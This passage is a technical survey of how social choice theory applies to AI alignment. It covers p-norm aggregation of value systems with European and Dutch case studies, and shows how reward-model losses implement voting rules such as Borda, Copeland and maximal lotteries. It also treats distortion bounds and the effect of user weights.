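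In tests on three sets of real preferences, people agreed so much that every method easily met the proportional standard. The angular mean clearly beat the ordinary average only after Baharav and colleagues selected subsets with more disagreement. The Proportional Sequential Borda rule did better still because, unlike any fixed scoring rule, it can adjust to each batch.

### Value systems

Two people can rank the same answers identically for different reasons, or rank the same value first and mean different things by it. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, therefore combine people's value systems rather than only their preference orders. A value system contains judgements, from −1 to 1, of how far each action promotes or undermines each value, and preferences between values, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. For example, in judging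 whether wearing black to a funeral promotes respect, someone raised in a Western culture might give a positive number, while someone from a culture where mourners wear white might give a negative one.

The method looks for the consensus numbers that minimise

$$U_p=\Big[\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,\big|T_i[j]-T_S[j]\big|^p\Big]^{1/p}$$

where $T_i[j]$ is user i's j-th number, $T_S[j]$ is the corresponding consensus number and $w_i$ is the user weight. It does this once for the judgements and once for the preferences. Following earlier work by Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, Lera-Leri and colleagues call p the "ethical principle". They describe p = 1 as utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and p = ∞ as egalitarian, because only the largest disagreement then counts.

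The same formula works on preference orders. Write a preference for A over B as 1 and the opposite preference as 0, so that six users have 1 and five have 0. For a consensus number x, the result depends on p as follows:

- With p = 1, the total is $6(1-x)+5x=6-x$, which is smallest at x = 1. The majority decides.
- With p = 2, the formula minimises $6(1-x)^2+5x^2$, and the answer is the average, 6/11, or about 0.55.
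- With p = ∞, only the larger of x and 1 − x counts, so x = 1/2.

In general, p = 1 gives the median of the users' numbers, p = 2 gives the weighted mean, and p = ∞ gives the midpoint between the two most extreme numbers. User weights have no effect at p = ∞, so the answer would also be 1/2 if ten users preferred A and one preferred B.

With p = 2, the formula for value systems differs from the squared Kemeny rule. It squares each disagreement separately, while the squared Kemeny rule adds up each person's disagreements and then squares the total. If the result has to be a strict ranking, every disagreement is 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing, and every finite p selects the Kemeny ranking, A≻B≻C. At p = ∞, all six rankings tie because each contradicts at least one user about A and B. The tie includes C≻B≻A, although all eleven users prefer B to C.

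### Two case studies

The first case study uses the European Values Study, a large survey, to build value systems for 34 countries. It covers two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its citizens who call religion important in their lives. These are the consensus preferences that Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, report, where a number above 0.5 puts religiosity first:

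| p | Equal weights | Weights by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the consensus changes from permissiveness to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞, the consensus is 0.58, the midpoint between the highest number (Georgia's 0.94) and the lowest (Czechia's 0.22). If Czechia's number had been 0, the midpoint would have been 0.47 and the consensus would have put permissiveness first, whatever the other 32 countries thought. The consensus is therefore easy to manipulate when p is large, because anyone near an extreme can shift it by exaggerating, whereas the median is much more robust.

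Minimising the largest disagreement does not determine every number in the consensus. For how far divorce promotes permissiveness, the 2022 paper reports a consensus of 0.234 at p = ∞ and the 2024 paper reports 0.159. Both are acceptable solutions because the largest disagreement is about same-sex parenthood, and the value for divorce can be any number that causes a smaller disagreement than that.

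Lera-Leri and colleagues present this study as an illustration of the method, and it would be a weak measure of European values. They measure how far divorce promotes religiosity by how much religious citizens approve of divorce. Denmark scores 0.53, which would mean that divorce strongly promotes religiosity there. More likely, many religious Danes accept divorce.

The second case study is closer to a real decision. In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six options and explained their choices. Researchers used these answers to estimate how 795 people ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They also estimated which values each person considered relevant to each option, writing 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant.

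With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place, and the other three values tied behind them. With p = 2, cost-effectiveness moved ahead of nature. With p = ∞, all five values tied. The largest gap between where any person ranked a value and where the consensus ranked it fell from three places to two, but the average gap rose by up to 8%.

The results for relevance were more extreme. With p = 1, every entry in the consensus was 0, because no value was relevant to any option for more than half of the participants. With p = ∞, every entry was 0.5, because for each entry at least one participant had answered 1 and another 0. A policymaker could learn about residents' reasons only from the table for p = 2, which gave the share of participants who considered each value relevant to each option. For example, 45% considered leadership relevant to the option in which the municipality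 takes charge.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with p before choosing a value. The consensus was halfway between the results for p = 1 and p = ∞ when p was near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. The same p can therefore give a consensus closer to the p = 1 result in one dataset and closer to the p = ∞ result in another, so a designer cannot choose one value as a moral principle and apply it everywhere.

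### Whether p = ∞ protects the worst-off person

Lera-Leri and colleagues justify the egalitarian label by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should arrange its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. But their formula uses the largest disagreement on any single judgement. The worst-off person would more naturally be the one with the largest total disagreement, and the two criteria can conflict sharply.

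Suppose ten users each make ten yes-or-no judgements, and each says no to a different one and yes to the other nine. Every judgement then has both a yes (1) and a no (0), so the consensus at p = ∞ is 0.5 throughout. Each user is 0.5 away on all ten judgements, a total of 5. If the consensus were yes to everything, each user would be 1 away on a single judgement, a total of 1. The supposedly egalitarian consensus is therefore five times further from every user.

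Something similar happened with the Dutch data, where the averages imply that a typical participant saw about 2.8 connections among the 30 combinations of value and option. An all-zero table is therefore about 2.8 away from the average participant in total, while a table full of 0.5s is exactly 15 away from everyone. Only someone who saw more than 15 connections would be closer to the second table.

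The obvious fix is to add up each person's disagreements before taking the maximum. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) defines the criterion this way, using a distance between whole value systems. For the eleven users' rankings, this version selects B≻A≻C, whereas taking the maximum over single judgements leaves all six rankings tied.

Even then, the person farthest from the consensus may not be badly off in any other way. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = ∞ for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, where few people benefit but those few benefit greatly. But a wheelchair user may well have ordinary opinions about most things, and the person farthest from the consensus may be a wealthy resident with eccentric views. They also suggest an intermediate p for public votes on part of a city's budget, to make up for low turnout among poorer residents.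 But raising p gives more influence to unusual opinions, whoever holds them. A designer who knows that poorer residents are underrepresented can correct this more directly with user weights.

The utilitarian label has a similar weakness, because minimising total disagreement maximises total welfare only if each unit of disagreement reduces everyone's welfare by the same amount. The same is true of the Kemeny ranking.

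### When nobody shares the consensus values

Abia Alonso and colleagues also object that the 2022 method came without a study of its ethical properties or the uses it suits. Marc Serramia co-wrote both papers, so this is partly self-criticism. One of their worries is that nobody may share the averaged judgements. For example, two people may both rank security first, but one thinks widespread gun ownership promotes it and the other thinks strict gun control does. The consensus then also ranks security first, but with a judgement of guns near zero, which neither person accepts.

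A finer list of values might help. Here, a designer could replace security with "personal security" and "public security", so that people who interpret security differently would reveal this in how they prioritise the two. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a longer version of the paper, also suggests leaving a value out of the consensus when people's interpretations of it are too far apart. If interpretations fall into clusters, the method could report several consensuses instead of one.

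Their other main worry is that a consensus about values may not lead to decisions that people support. A small example shows how serious this can be. Suppose that an assistant adds warnings if the importance of each value, multiplied by how far warnings promote it, gives a positive total:

| | Importance of safety | Importance of clarity | Effect of warnings on safety | Effect of warnings on clarity | Total |
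|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Emil | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Dina cares only about safety and thinks warnings slightly reduce it by scaring people off treatment. Emil cares only about clarity and thinks warnings slightly reduce it. Both oppose warnings, but the averaged value system supports them. Combining judgements and importance separately can therefore overturn a unanimous preference that almost any rule for combining preference orders would respect.

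Abia and colleagues propose minimal decision divergence, which chooses the value system whose decisions differ least from those each person's own value system would produce. With Dina and Emil, it would rule out the average. The method needs a list of the decisions in advance, and the work grows with the length of that list, so it suits a city budget with a few dozen proposals better than an assistant that might be asked anything. Comparing decisions also brings the method closer to combining preferences over actions, with values used mainly to explain the result.

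### Letting participants choose the principle

In all these methods, a designer chooses p. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose deriving p from the participants' views instead. Each person gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they prefer the utilitarian principle to the egalitarian one. The method combines these numbers using many values of p, averages the results, and turns the average into a single p for combining everyone's value systems.

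The principles people endorse can conflict with their interests. In one example, a utilitarian called Charlie wants a metro station near his house, but his principle favours building stations in the most crowded districts. Another citizen wants an egalitarian principle for hospitals and a utilitarian one for the metro, so using a single p for every decision would misrepresent his views.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on data from the European Social Survey and artificial data on people's principles. It did better than the alternatives on measures of representation and fairness when people's principles reflected their personal values. It also did better when the measures included people's principles, but this is less impressive because the competing methods did not use that information.

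The proposal still leaves the designer to decide how to combine the views about principles, and averaging over many values of p is itself a rule that nobody voted for. The labels also matter, because a participant who asks for equal treatment gets a p that gives more weight to the largest disagreements, which may not help the worst-off person. It would be more honest to show participants the possible results and what each would mean for different people.

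### Preferences, values and reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues make the more basic objection that preferences do not capture what people value or why. A ranking of answers leaves out the content of ideas such as honesty or care, which people use to explain and criticise their choices. Some values may also be impossible to measure on a common scale. And a theory of how to satisfy preferences does not establish which ones deserve to be satisfied. They conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

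Value systems partly address this. The six users who prefer a direct answer might think that warnings frighten people away from treatment they need, or they might just find warnings irritating. Their rankings would be the same either way, but their value systems would differ. The Dutch study also asked people to give reasons in their own words, which is much more informative than a ranking.

The rest of the objection still holds. The method turns those explanations into ones and zeros before combining them, so the consensus contains no argument to examine or dispute. A 0.5 between two values means indifference, so users cannot record that they find the two impossible to compare. Every judgement also enters the formula unchanged, whether it comes from careful thought, a factual mistake or prejudice.

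Negotiations over a standard can fail. If the eleven users discuss warnings at length and still disagree, the assistant has to give some answer, and the group needs a rule for choosing it. Discussion may reduce the disagreement, so it makes sense to ask for people's reasons before combining their preferences, and to use a formula only for whatever remains.

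## How AI training combines users' comparisons

Developers fit a reward model using a loss function, a formula for how badly the model fits the annotators' comparisons. The loss function determines the voting rule that combines those comparisons, though developers rarely choose the rule themselves. Small changes to the procedure can change which answer wins.

### From the Bradley–Terry loss to Borda scores

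If an annotator prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$, the Bradley–Terry loss for that comparison is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right)$$

where r is the reward. The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Training minimises the sum over all comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues prove which voting rule is behind this in an ideal case, where the developer has unlimited labels, annotators compare every pair equally often, and each answer can have any reward, regardless of the others' rewards. Here, P(y≻z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and σ(t) = $1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the share the model predicts when y's reward exceeds z's by t.

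1. Raising r(y) slightly changes the total loss in proportion to $\sum_z [\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)]$, where z runs over the other answers.
2. At the minimum this sum is zero for every answer, so each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins.
3. Let $f(t)=\sum_z \sigma(t-r(z))$, where z now runs over all the answers. Comparing y with itself adds one half, so f(r(y)) is y's actual wins plus one half.
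4. The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t. An answer with more wins therefore has a higher reward.

The total number of wins is the Borda score in another unit, so the rewards rank the answers as Borda's rule does. In the health example, the answer with warnings (B) gets 16 points, the direct answer (A) gets 12 and referral (C) gets 5. Setting A's reward at 0, the loss is smallest when B's is 0.55 and C's is −0.97. These rewards fit the totals exactly but the individual comparisons poorly:

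| Comparison | Users who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 55% | 37% |
| A is better than C | 55% | 73% |
| B is better than C | 100% | 82% |

The developer then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\gamma r}$, where a larger γ lets the model move further from its original behaviour. If the original model gives each kind of answer a third of the time, B's share rises to 56% with γ = 1 and to 94% with γ = 5. If it instead gives direct answers 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, B's share rises from 5% to only 9% with γ = 1. The answers ranked highest in the Borda order therefore gain the most, but they are not necessarily the ones users see most often.

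Borda's rule is open to dispute. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours broadly acceptable answers over those that divide people, and that critics think it rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example it calls counterintuitive, in which five people choose a colour. Three put blue first, but Borda's rule picks red, which all five rank first or second. But an assistant that must give everyone the same answer has some reason to choose one that nobody ranks last.

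### Majority labels

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks each option by how many others it beats by majority. In the health example, A comes first because a majority prefers it to each of the other two options.

This step changed the winner, even though it looks like data cleaning, because it makes a 6–5 vote count as much as an 11–0 vote. B's lead under Borda's rule came entirely from its unanimous win over C. If the five users in the minority really want warnings and are not mistaken, the step deletes their preferences from the data.

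### When the reward model cannot fit every ranking

In practice, reward models calculate an answer's score from its features, using parameters that all answers share, rather than giving each answer an independent score. This lets them score answers that no annotator has seen. In the simplest version, the linear model, the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

This restriction can change the winner too. Suppose caution is the only feature, with values of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The reward is then a constant times caution, so B can never come first. Fitting this model to the eleven users' comparisons gives a negative constant, which puts A first despite B's higher Borda score.

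The restriction can even reverse a preference that everyone shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved this for linear rewards and a broad class of loss functions that includes Bradley–Terry. An example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how it happens with a single user. This user cares ten times as much about caution as about detail, and the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1:

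| Answer | Detail | Caution | User's score | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The user prefers answer a to both b and c, and prefers c to b. Answer a differs greatly from b and c in detail, so putting weight on detail reduces the loss a lot. Answers b and c differ only slightly, so ranking them correctly reduces the loss very little. Training therefore puts almost all the weight on detail and ranks b above c.

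With several users, disagreement can also keep the weights small without any explicit limit on them. If some users prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, training penalizes a large gap between the two rewards, whichever is higher. As a result, the comparisons with the largest differences have the most influence on the weights.

The problem can still occur with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width, given suitable limits on their parameters. Their example for a polynomial of degree d needs d(d+1) + 2 answers, which is four for a linear model and 112 for degree ten. These proofs show that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. The linear version also assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the reward.

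Hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and an AI system or a person judges answers by each one. Reversing a unanimous preference would then mean rewarding an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful. They show that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the feature differences between compared answers are all the same size and cover all directions evenly. Developers could try to approximate this when they choose which answers to compare, but even then, the rewards might not follow majority preferences.

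Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each answer's linear reward and find the smallest total correction that makes the ranking respect unanimous and majority preferences. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they first drop enough of them to break it. The size of the correction measures how badly the features fit the group's preferences. A new answer has no correction, so they also train the linear part to make fewer mistakes by itself. On a real dataset about deliberation, this reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16% compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

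Adding features can also make a model fit worse. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses an example that matches the three users whose majorities form a cycle. To fit the two-thirds majorities, each answer's reward would have to exceed the next one's by 0.69 all the way round the cycle, which is impossible. A model whose features don't distinguish A from C avoids the cycle, but it has to predict an even split between them. In the paper's tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit.

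### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect fit to the comparisons would not show how much users care. Here are two ways the eleven users might value the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: each of the six | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Case 1: each of the five | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Case 1: total | 3.6 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Case 2: each of the six | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2: each of the five | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
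| Case 2: total | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The preference orders are the same in both cases, but B has the highest total welfare in the first and A in the second. A rule that uses only the orders must choose the same answer both times. Choosing A loses more than half of the possible welfare in the first case, and choosing B loses almost three-quarters in the second.

Distortion measures this kind of loss as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare that a rule achieves from limited preference information. A distortion of 3 means that the rule always achieves at least a third of the best possible average. The measure assumes that a welfare of 0.6 means the same for one person as for another, which is the comparison that Arrow rejected.

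If users always choose the answer they value more, and their utilities are otherwise unrestricted, no rule that picks an answer without randomness has finite distortion. When six users prefer A and five prefer B, choosing A is arbitrarily bad if the six barely care and the five care a great deal. Choosing B is just as bad if only the six care. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) gets finite bounds by assuming that utilities are weighted sums of d features, with all users' weights on the same scale. The best randomized rules then have distortion proportional to $\sqrt d$, regardless of the number of answers. Without randomness, distortion is at least proportional to $d^2$. Language models represent text with thousands of features, so even the better bound is a weak guarantee.

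Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead assume that people choose with some randomness. A user who values x at u(x) and y at u(y) prefers x with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

where a larger β means more consistent choices. This helps because the randomness carries information about strength. With β = 5, a user picks the better answer 99% of the time if the gap is 1, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.1.

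Pooling different people's choices destroys some of this information. With β = 5, suppose that 20% of users value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority's near-certain choices almost exactly cancel the majority's hesitant ones, so every comparison comes out about 50–50. Yet the minority's favourite has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many answers, no rule can reliably find it. By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that every rule then has a distortion of at least

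$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

in the worst case when there are many answers. D is about 2.5 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for large β.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One rule achieves this limit by drawing answers at random from a maximal lottery. This is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats, meaning that if a random user compares one answer drawn from each, the user is at least as likely to prefer the maximal lottery's answer as the other one. At least one maximal lottery always exists.

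When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. The eleven users would therefore get A every time, so the randomness would not help the five. With the two extra users who have the order C≻A≻B, the majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives A with probability 9/13, C with probability 3/13 and B with probability 1/13. This mixture ties with each single answer in expected votes. But it gives C, which refers people to a doctor, three times as often as B, which answers with warnings, although eleven of the thirteen users prefer B to C. C gets this larger share because it is the only answer that beats A.

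Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. The developer trains a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without giving each answer a single score. The language model is then trained against versions of itself until no rival model's answers would win more than half of the comparisons against its own. As with RLHF, a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

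*Distortion of AI Alignment* gives these bounds:

| Method | No limit on changing the model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning (maximal lotteries) | D | D |
| RLHF (Borda's rule) | at most D², and at least about β when β is large | can grow exponentially with β |

For β = 5, D² is about 6.4. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that doesn't train a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

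The proof for Nash learning uses the fact that the S-shaped curve that turns utility gaps into choices lies between two sets of straight lines whose slopes have a ratio of D. Because the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, the lines imply that its average welfare is at least 1/D of the best policy's. Borda's rule compares answers with an average opponent instead of with the best policy, so its proof has to use the lines twice, which gives a factor of D².

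RLHF does worse when there is a limit on how far training can move the model, because the reward model may be accurate about answers the trained model can rarely give. Suppose that almost every comparison involves an answer c, which most users love but the original model almost never gives. The developer can't move the model far enough to produce c often, so the choice is between a and b. Most users slightly prefer a, while a tiny minority loves b. That minority can make b win slightly more often against c than a does, so b gets the higher reward and the model learns to give it, even though the average user would have been much better off with a. If developers choose the two answers in a pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed β.

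The same mathematics applies to leaderboards that rank AI models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues show that, when β is large, the top model on such a leaderboard could be about β times less useful on average than another model on the list.

### A second comparison from each annotator

When annotators split evenly between two answers, asking each of them to compare the same answers again can show whether they are indifferent or divided into two opposed camps. If indifferent annotators choose at random, they will repeat their first choice about half the time. Members of firmly opposed camps would almost always repeat theirs.

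The distinction matters if a developer wants to do more than maximise the average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities would rank the first answer higher. They report that, under mild conditions in models with linear utilities, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how types of preference are distributed. Asking annotators to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, can also help.

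These extra answers help only if the developer records which labels came from the same person and uses a training method that takes this into account. RLHF and Nash learning both pool the labels, and the lower bound of D still applies to them when each user makes several comparisons.

### Comparison with the Kemeny ranking

All of these rules can work from the same table of pairwise votes as the Kemeny ranking, but they don't always agree with it:

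| Rule | Eleven users | Thirteen users |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on individual labels (Borda) | B first | B first |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels (Copeland) | A first | three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | always A | A 69%, C 23%, B 8% |
| Kemeny ranking | A≻B≻C | A≻B≻C |

The unanimous vote for B over C explains the first row. The Kemeny ranking satisfies all eleven users on that pair by putting B anywhere above C, so the vote doesn't affect whether A or B comes first. But under Bradley–Terry training, the same vote keeps raising B's reward until it exceeds A's.

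For the thirteen users, Copeland's rule produces a tie because each answer wins one contest. The maximal lottery doesn't rank the answers, which is a drawback if a policy sometimes forbids the first choice. Choosing answers at random also makes an assistant less predictable, since the same user might get a direct answer on Monday and a referral on Tuesday.

A ranking can have a small total distance and still lead to low welfare. Gölz and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when users choose without randomness, Borda's rule and every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. The Kemeny ranking always puts the Condorcet winner first, so it also has infinite distortion in this case.

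### Building other voting rules into the loss

A developer who prefers another rule can try changing the loss. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, one way to get Copeland's rule is to weight the Bradley–Terry loss so that only the majority's choice in each pair counts. Identifying the majority requires several labels per pair.

An and colleagues, whose penalty for approximating the Kemeny ranking came up earlier, also propose a "soft Copeland" loss for individual labels. If Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's, and y is 1 if the annotator chose the first and −1 otherwise, the loss is

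$$-y\tanh\left[k\left(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\right)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

The first term levels off as the gap grows, so a very large gap counts for little more than a clear one. The second term stops the rewards from growing without limit. For a single pair, An and colleagues prove that the loss favours the majority's choice.

With three or more answers, the loss doesn't necessarily reproduce Copeland's rule. If λ is large, the gaps stay small and the first term is almost a straight line. Each reward is then proportional to the answer's total margin over the others, which gives the Borda order. If λ is very small, the gaps grow until the first term depends only on which answer is ahead. The ranking that agrees with the most votes, called the Kemeny ranking, then minimizes the total. For the eleven users, the loss therefore puts B first when λ is large and A first when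 it is small. Engineers might adjust λ to make training more stable, but their choice would also determine which of the two camps gets its way.

Other proposals have a similar adjustable setting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a family of rules intended to represent groups in proportion to their size, but only the rule at the extreme setting always follows the majority order when there is one. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that requirements built into training as penalties can fail silently. A developer should therefore test the finished model on profiles like the eleven users', where the correct result under each rule is known, instead of inferring from the loss's name which rule the model follows.

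### Why standard training may work better than the theory suggests

RLHF has worked well in practice even though it violates many voting principles. To explain why, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that it follows majorities and chooses Condorcet winners under conditions they consider mild. According to Dong and colleagues, the main condition is that only one annotator labels each comparison.

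With one label per pair, the winner gets 100% of the votes and the loser none, so adding up votes and counting majority wins give the same ranking. But that label is one person's choice, which may differ from the group's majority. If a random member of the eleven labels each pair, A wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, because each is a 6–5 split. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. If thousands of health questions each have one label per pair, the model is likely to pool them, so its ranking again depends on vote shares, as under Borda's rule. The argument is therefore more convincing when most annotators agree, because a single label then usually matches the majority.

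*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* addresses the worry about welfare more directly. Gölz and colleagues' exponential bound relies on annotators comparing answers very different from those the original model gives, and they left open what happens when the compared answers match the model's own. The later paper proves that RLHF can then produce a model almost as useful on average as the best possible one. If the answers don't match, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can limit this loss by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train. Even when average usefulness is high, a small group can still lose a lot, such as users who need warnings that most people find unnecessary.

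## How much weight each user should get

Counting everyone equally is already a choice of weights. A user weight is a number that multiplies one user's disagreement before a rule adds it to everyone else's. The weighted Kemeny ranking is the ranking σ with the smallest

$$\sum_i w_i\,K(\pi_i,\sigma)$$

where $\pi_i$ is user i's order, $w_i$ is that user's weight and K is the Kendall tau distance. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every total.

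In the health example, suppose that each of the six who want a direct answer keeps a weight of 1, and each of the five who want warnings gets a weight of w:

| Ranking | Weighted total | w = 1 | w = 1.19 | w = 1.2 | w = 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 10w | 10 | 11.9 | 12 | 12.1 |
| B≻A≻C | 6 + 5w | 11 | 11.95 | 12 | 12.05 |
| B≻C≻A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The other three rankings never have the lowest total. When w passes 1.2, the Kemeny ranking changes from A≻B≻C to B≻C≻A, and the direct answer falls from first place to last. The compromise, B≻A≻C, is never the only ranking with the lowest total, because its total is always halfway between the totals of those two.

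The result changes at w = 1.2 because the five users' combined weight then reaches 6, the same as that of the six. Under Kemeny's rule, if users who share a ranking hold more than half of the total weight, their ranking becomes the result. Raising w from 1.19 to 1.21 therefore switches the result from the six users' ranking to the five users' ranking, while raising it from 0.5 to 1.1 has no effect. A designer who could defend any weight between 1 and 1.5 could defend either group's ranking. If the groups had nine and two members, each of the two would need a weight above 4.5 to change the result, so small differences in weight matter most when the groups are close in size.

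Other rules have different thresholds. Borda's rule, which ordinary reward-model training follows in the ideal case, puts B first whenever w is above 0.6.

### Why weights vanish at p = ∞

Squaring the distances makes the result less sensitive to weights. More generally, suppose a rule raises each user's distance to the power p, multiplies it by the user's weight and adds up the results. The weights at which each ranking wins are then:

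| p | A≻B≻C (the six's order) | B≻A≻C (compromise) | B≻C≻A (the five's order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w below 1.2 | never alone | w above 1.2 |
| 2 | w below 0.4 | w from 0.4 to 3.6 | w above 3.6 |
| 3 | w below 0.17 | w from 0.17 to 8.4 | w above 8.4 |
| 10 | w below 0.001 | w from 0.001 to 1,228 | w above 1,228 |

The p-norm formula for combining value systems ends by taking a p-th root, so giving someone a weight of w has the same effect as multiplying their disagreement by $w^{1/p}$. A weight of 10 multiplies it by 10 when p = 1, by 3.16 when p = 2 and by only 1.02 when p = 100. As p approaches infinity, every positive weight acts as 1, so someone with a millionth of the usual weight counts as much as anyone else, and only a weight of zero removes them.

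This is why weighting countries by population changed the consensus in the European study by Lera-Leri and colleagues when p = 1 but not when p = ∞.

A designer who wants weights to matter in a worst-case rule can multiply each user's distance by their weight and minimise the largest $w_i d_i$. For the eleven users, this rule picks the compromise only if w is between 0.5 and 2. It makes the strong assumption that a user with a weight of 2 is as badly off as a user with a weight of 1 at twice the distance.

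### Equality and population share

Social choice theorists call equal treatment of users "anonymity", meaning that swapping two users' preference rankings must not change the result. It is appealing because nobody has to prove that their view matters, and a designer cannot adjust the weights until a favoured answer wins. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) doubt that it is the right requirement for AI systems. A system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody, and anonymity forbids giving extra consideration to the people a decision affects most.

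Equal weighting also requires deciding whether to weight groups or individual people equally. In the European example, giving each country equal weight meant that one Icelander counted more than 200 times as much as one German. Weighting groups by population is therefore a way to treat people equally, and the same reasoning applies to annotators. If a tenth of the annotators represent 30% of the users, tripling those annotators' weight brings each user's influence closer to equal.

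But a group's share of the influence can differ from its share of the weight. With equal weights, the six users have 55% of the total, yet the combined ranking under Kemeny's rule matches theirs exactly.

### Influence in proportion to size

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* turns this complaint into a formal condition. Let $s_k$ be the share of users whose favourite is answer k, and let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the system gives that answer. Population-proportional alignment requires

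$$\pi_k \ge \alpha\, s_k$$

for every answer, where α is above 0 and a value of 1 means perfect proportionality. Neither Borda's rule nor the maximal lottery satisfies the condition for any α. With the eleven users, Borda's rule always gives B and the maximal lottery always gives A, so one camp's favourite has a probability of zero.

Drawing a user at random each time and giving that user's favourite would meet the condition perfectly. But pairwise comparisons don't show how many people have each favourite. Suppose half of one population has the order A≻B≻C and half has C≻B≻A. In a second population, half has B≻A≻C and half has C≻A≻B. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both populations, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second.

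The proposed method instead uses an upper limit on $s_k$. Everyone whose favourite is answer $k$ prefers it to every other answer, so $s_k$ cannot exceed the answer's smallest share of the vote in any pairwise contest. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit. For the eleven users, the limits are 6/11 for A, 5/11 for B and 0 for C, so the assistant gives a direct answer 55% of the time and warnings 45% of the time. The probabilities change gradually with the weights. As w rises from 1.19 to 1.21, the probability of A falls only from 50.2% to 49.8%.

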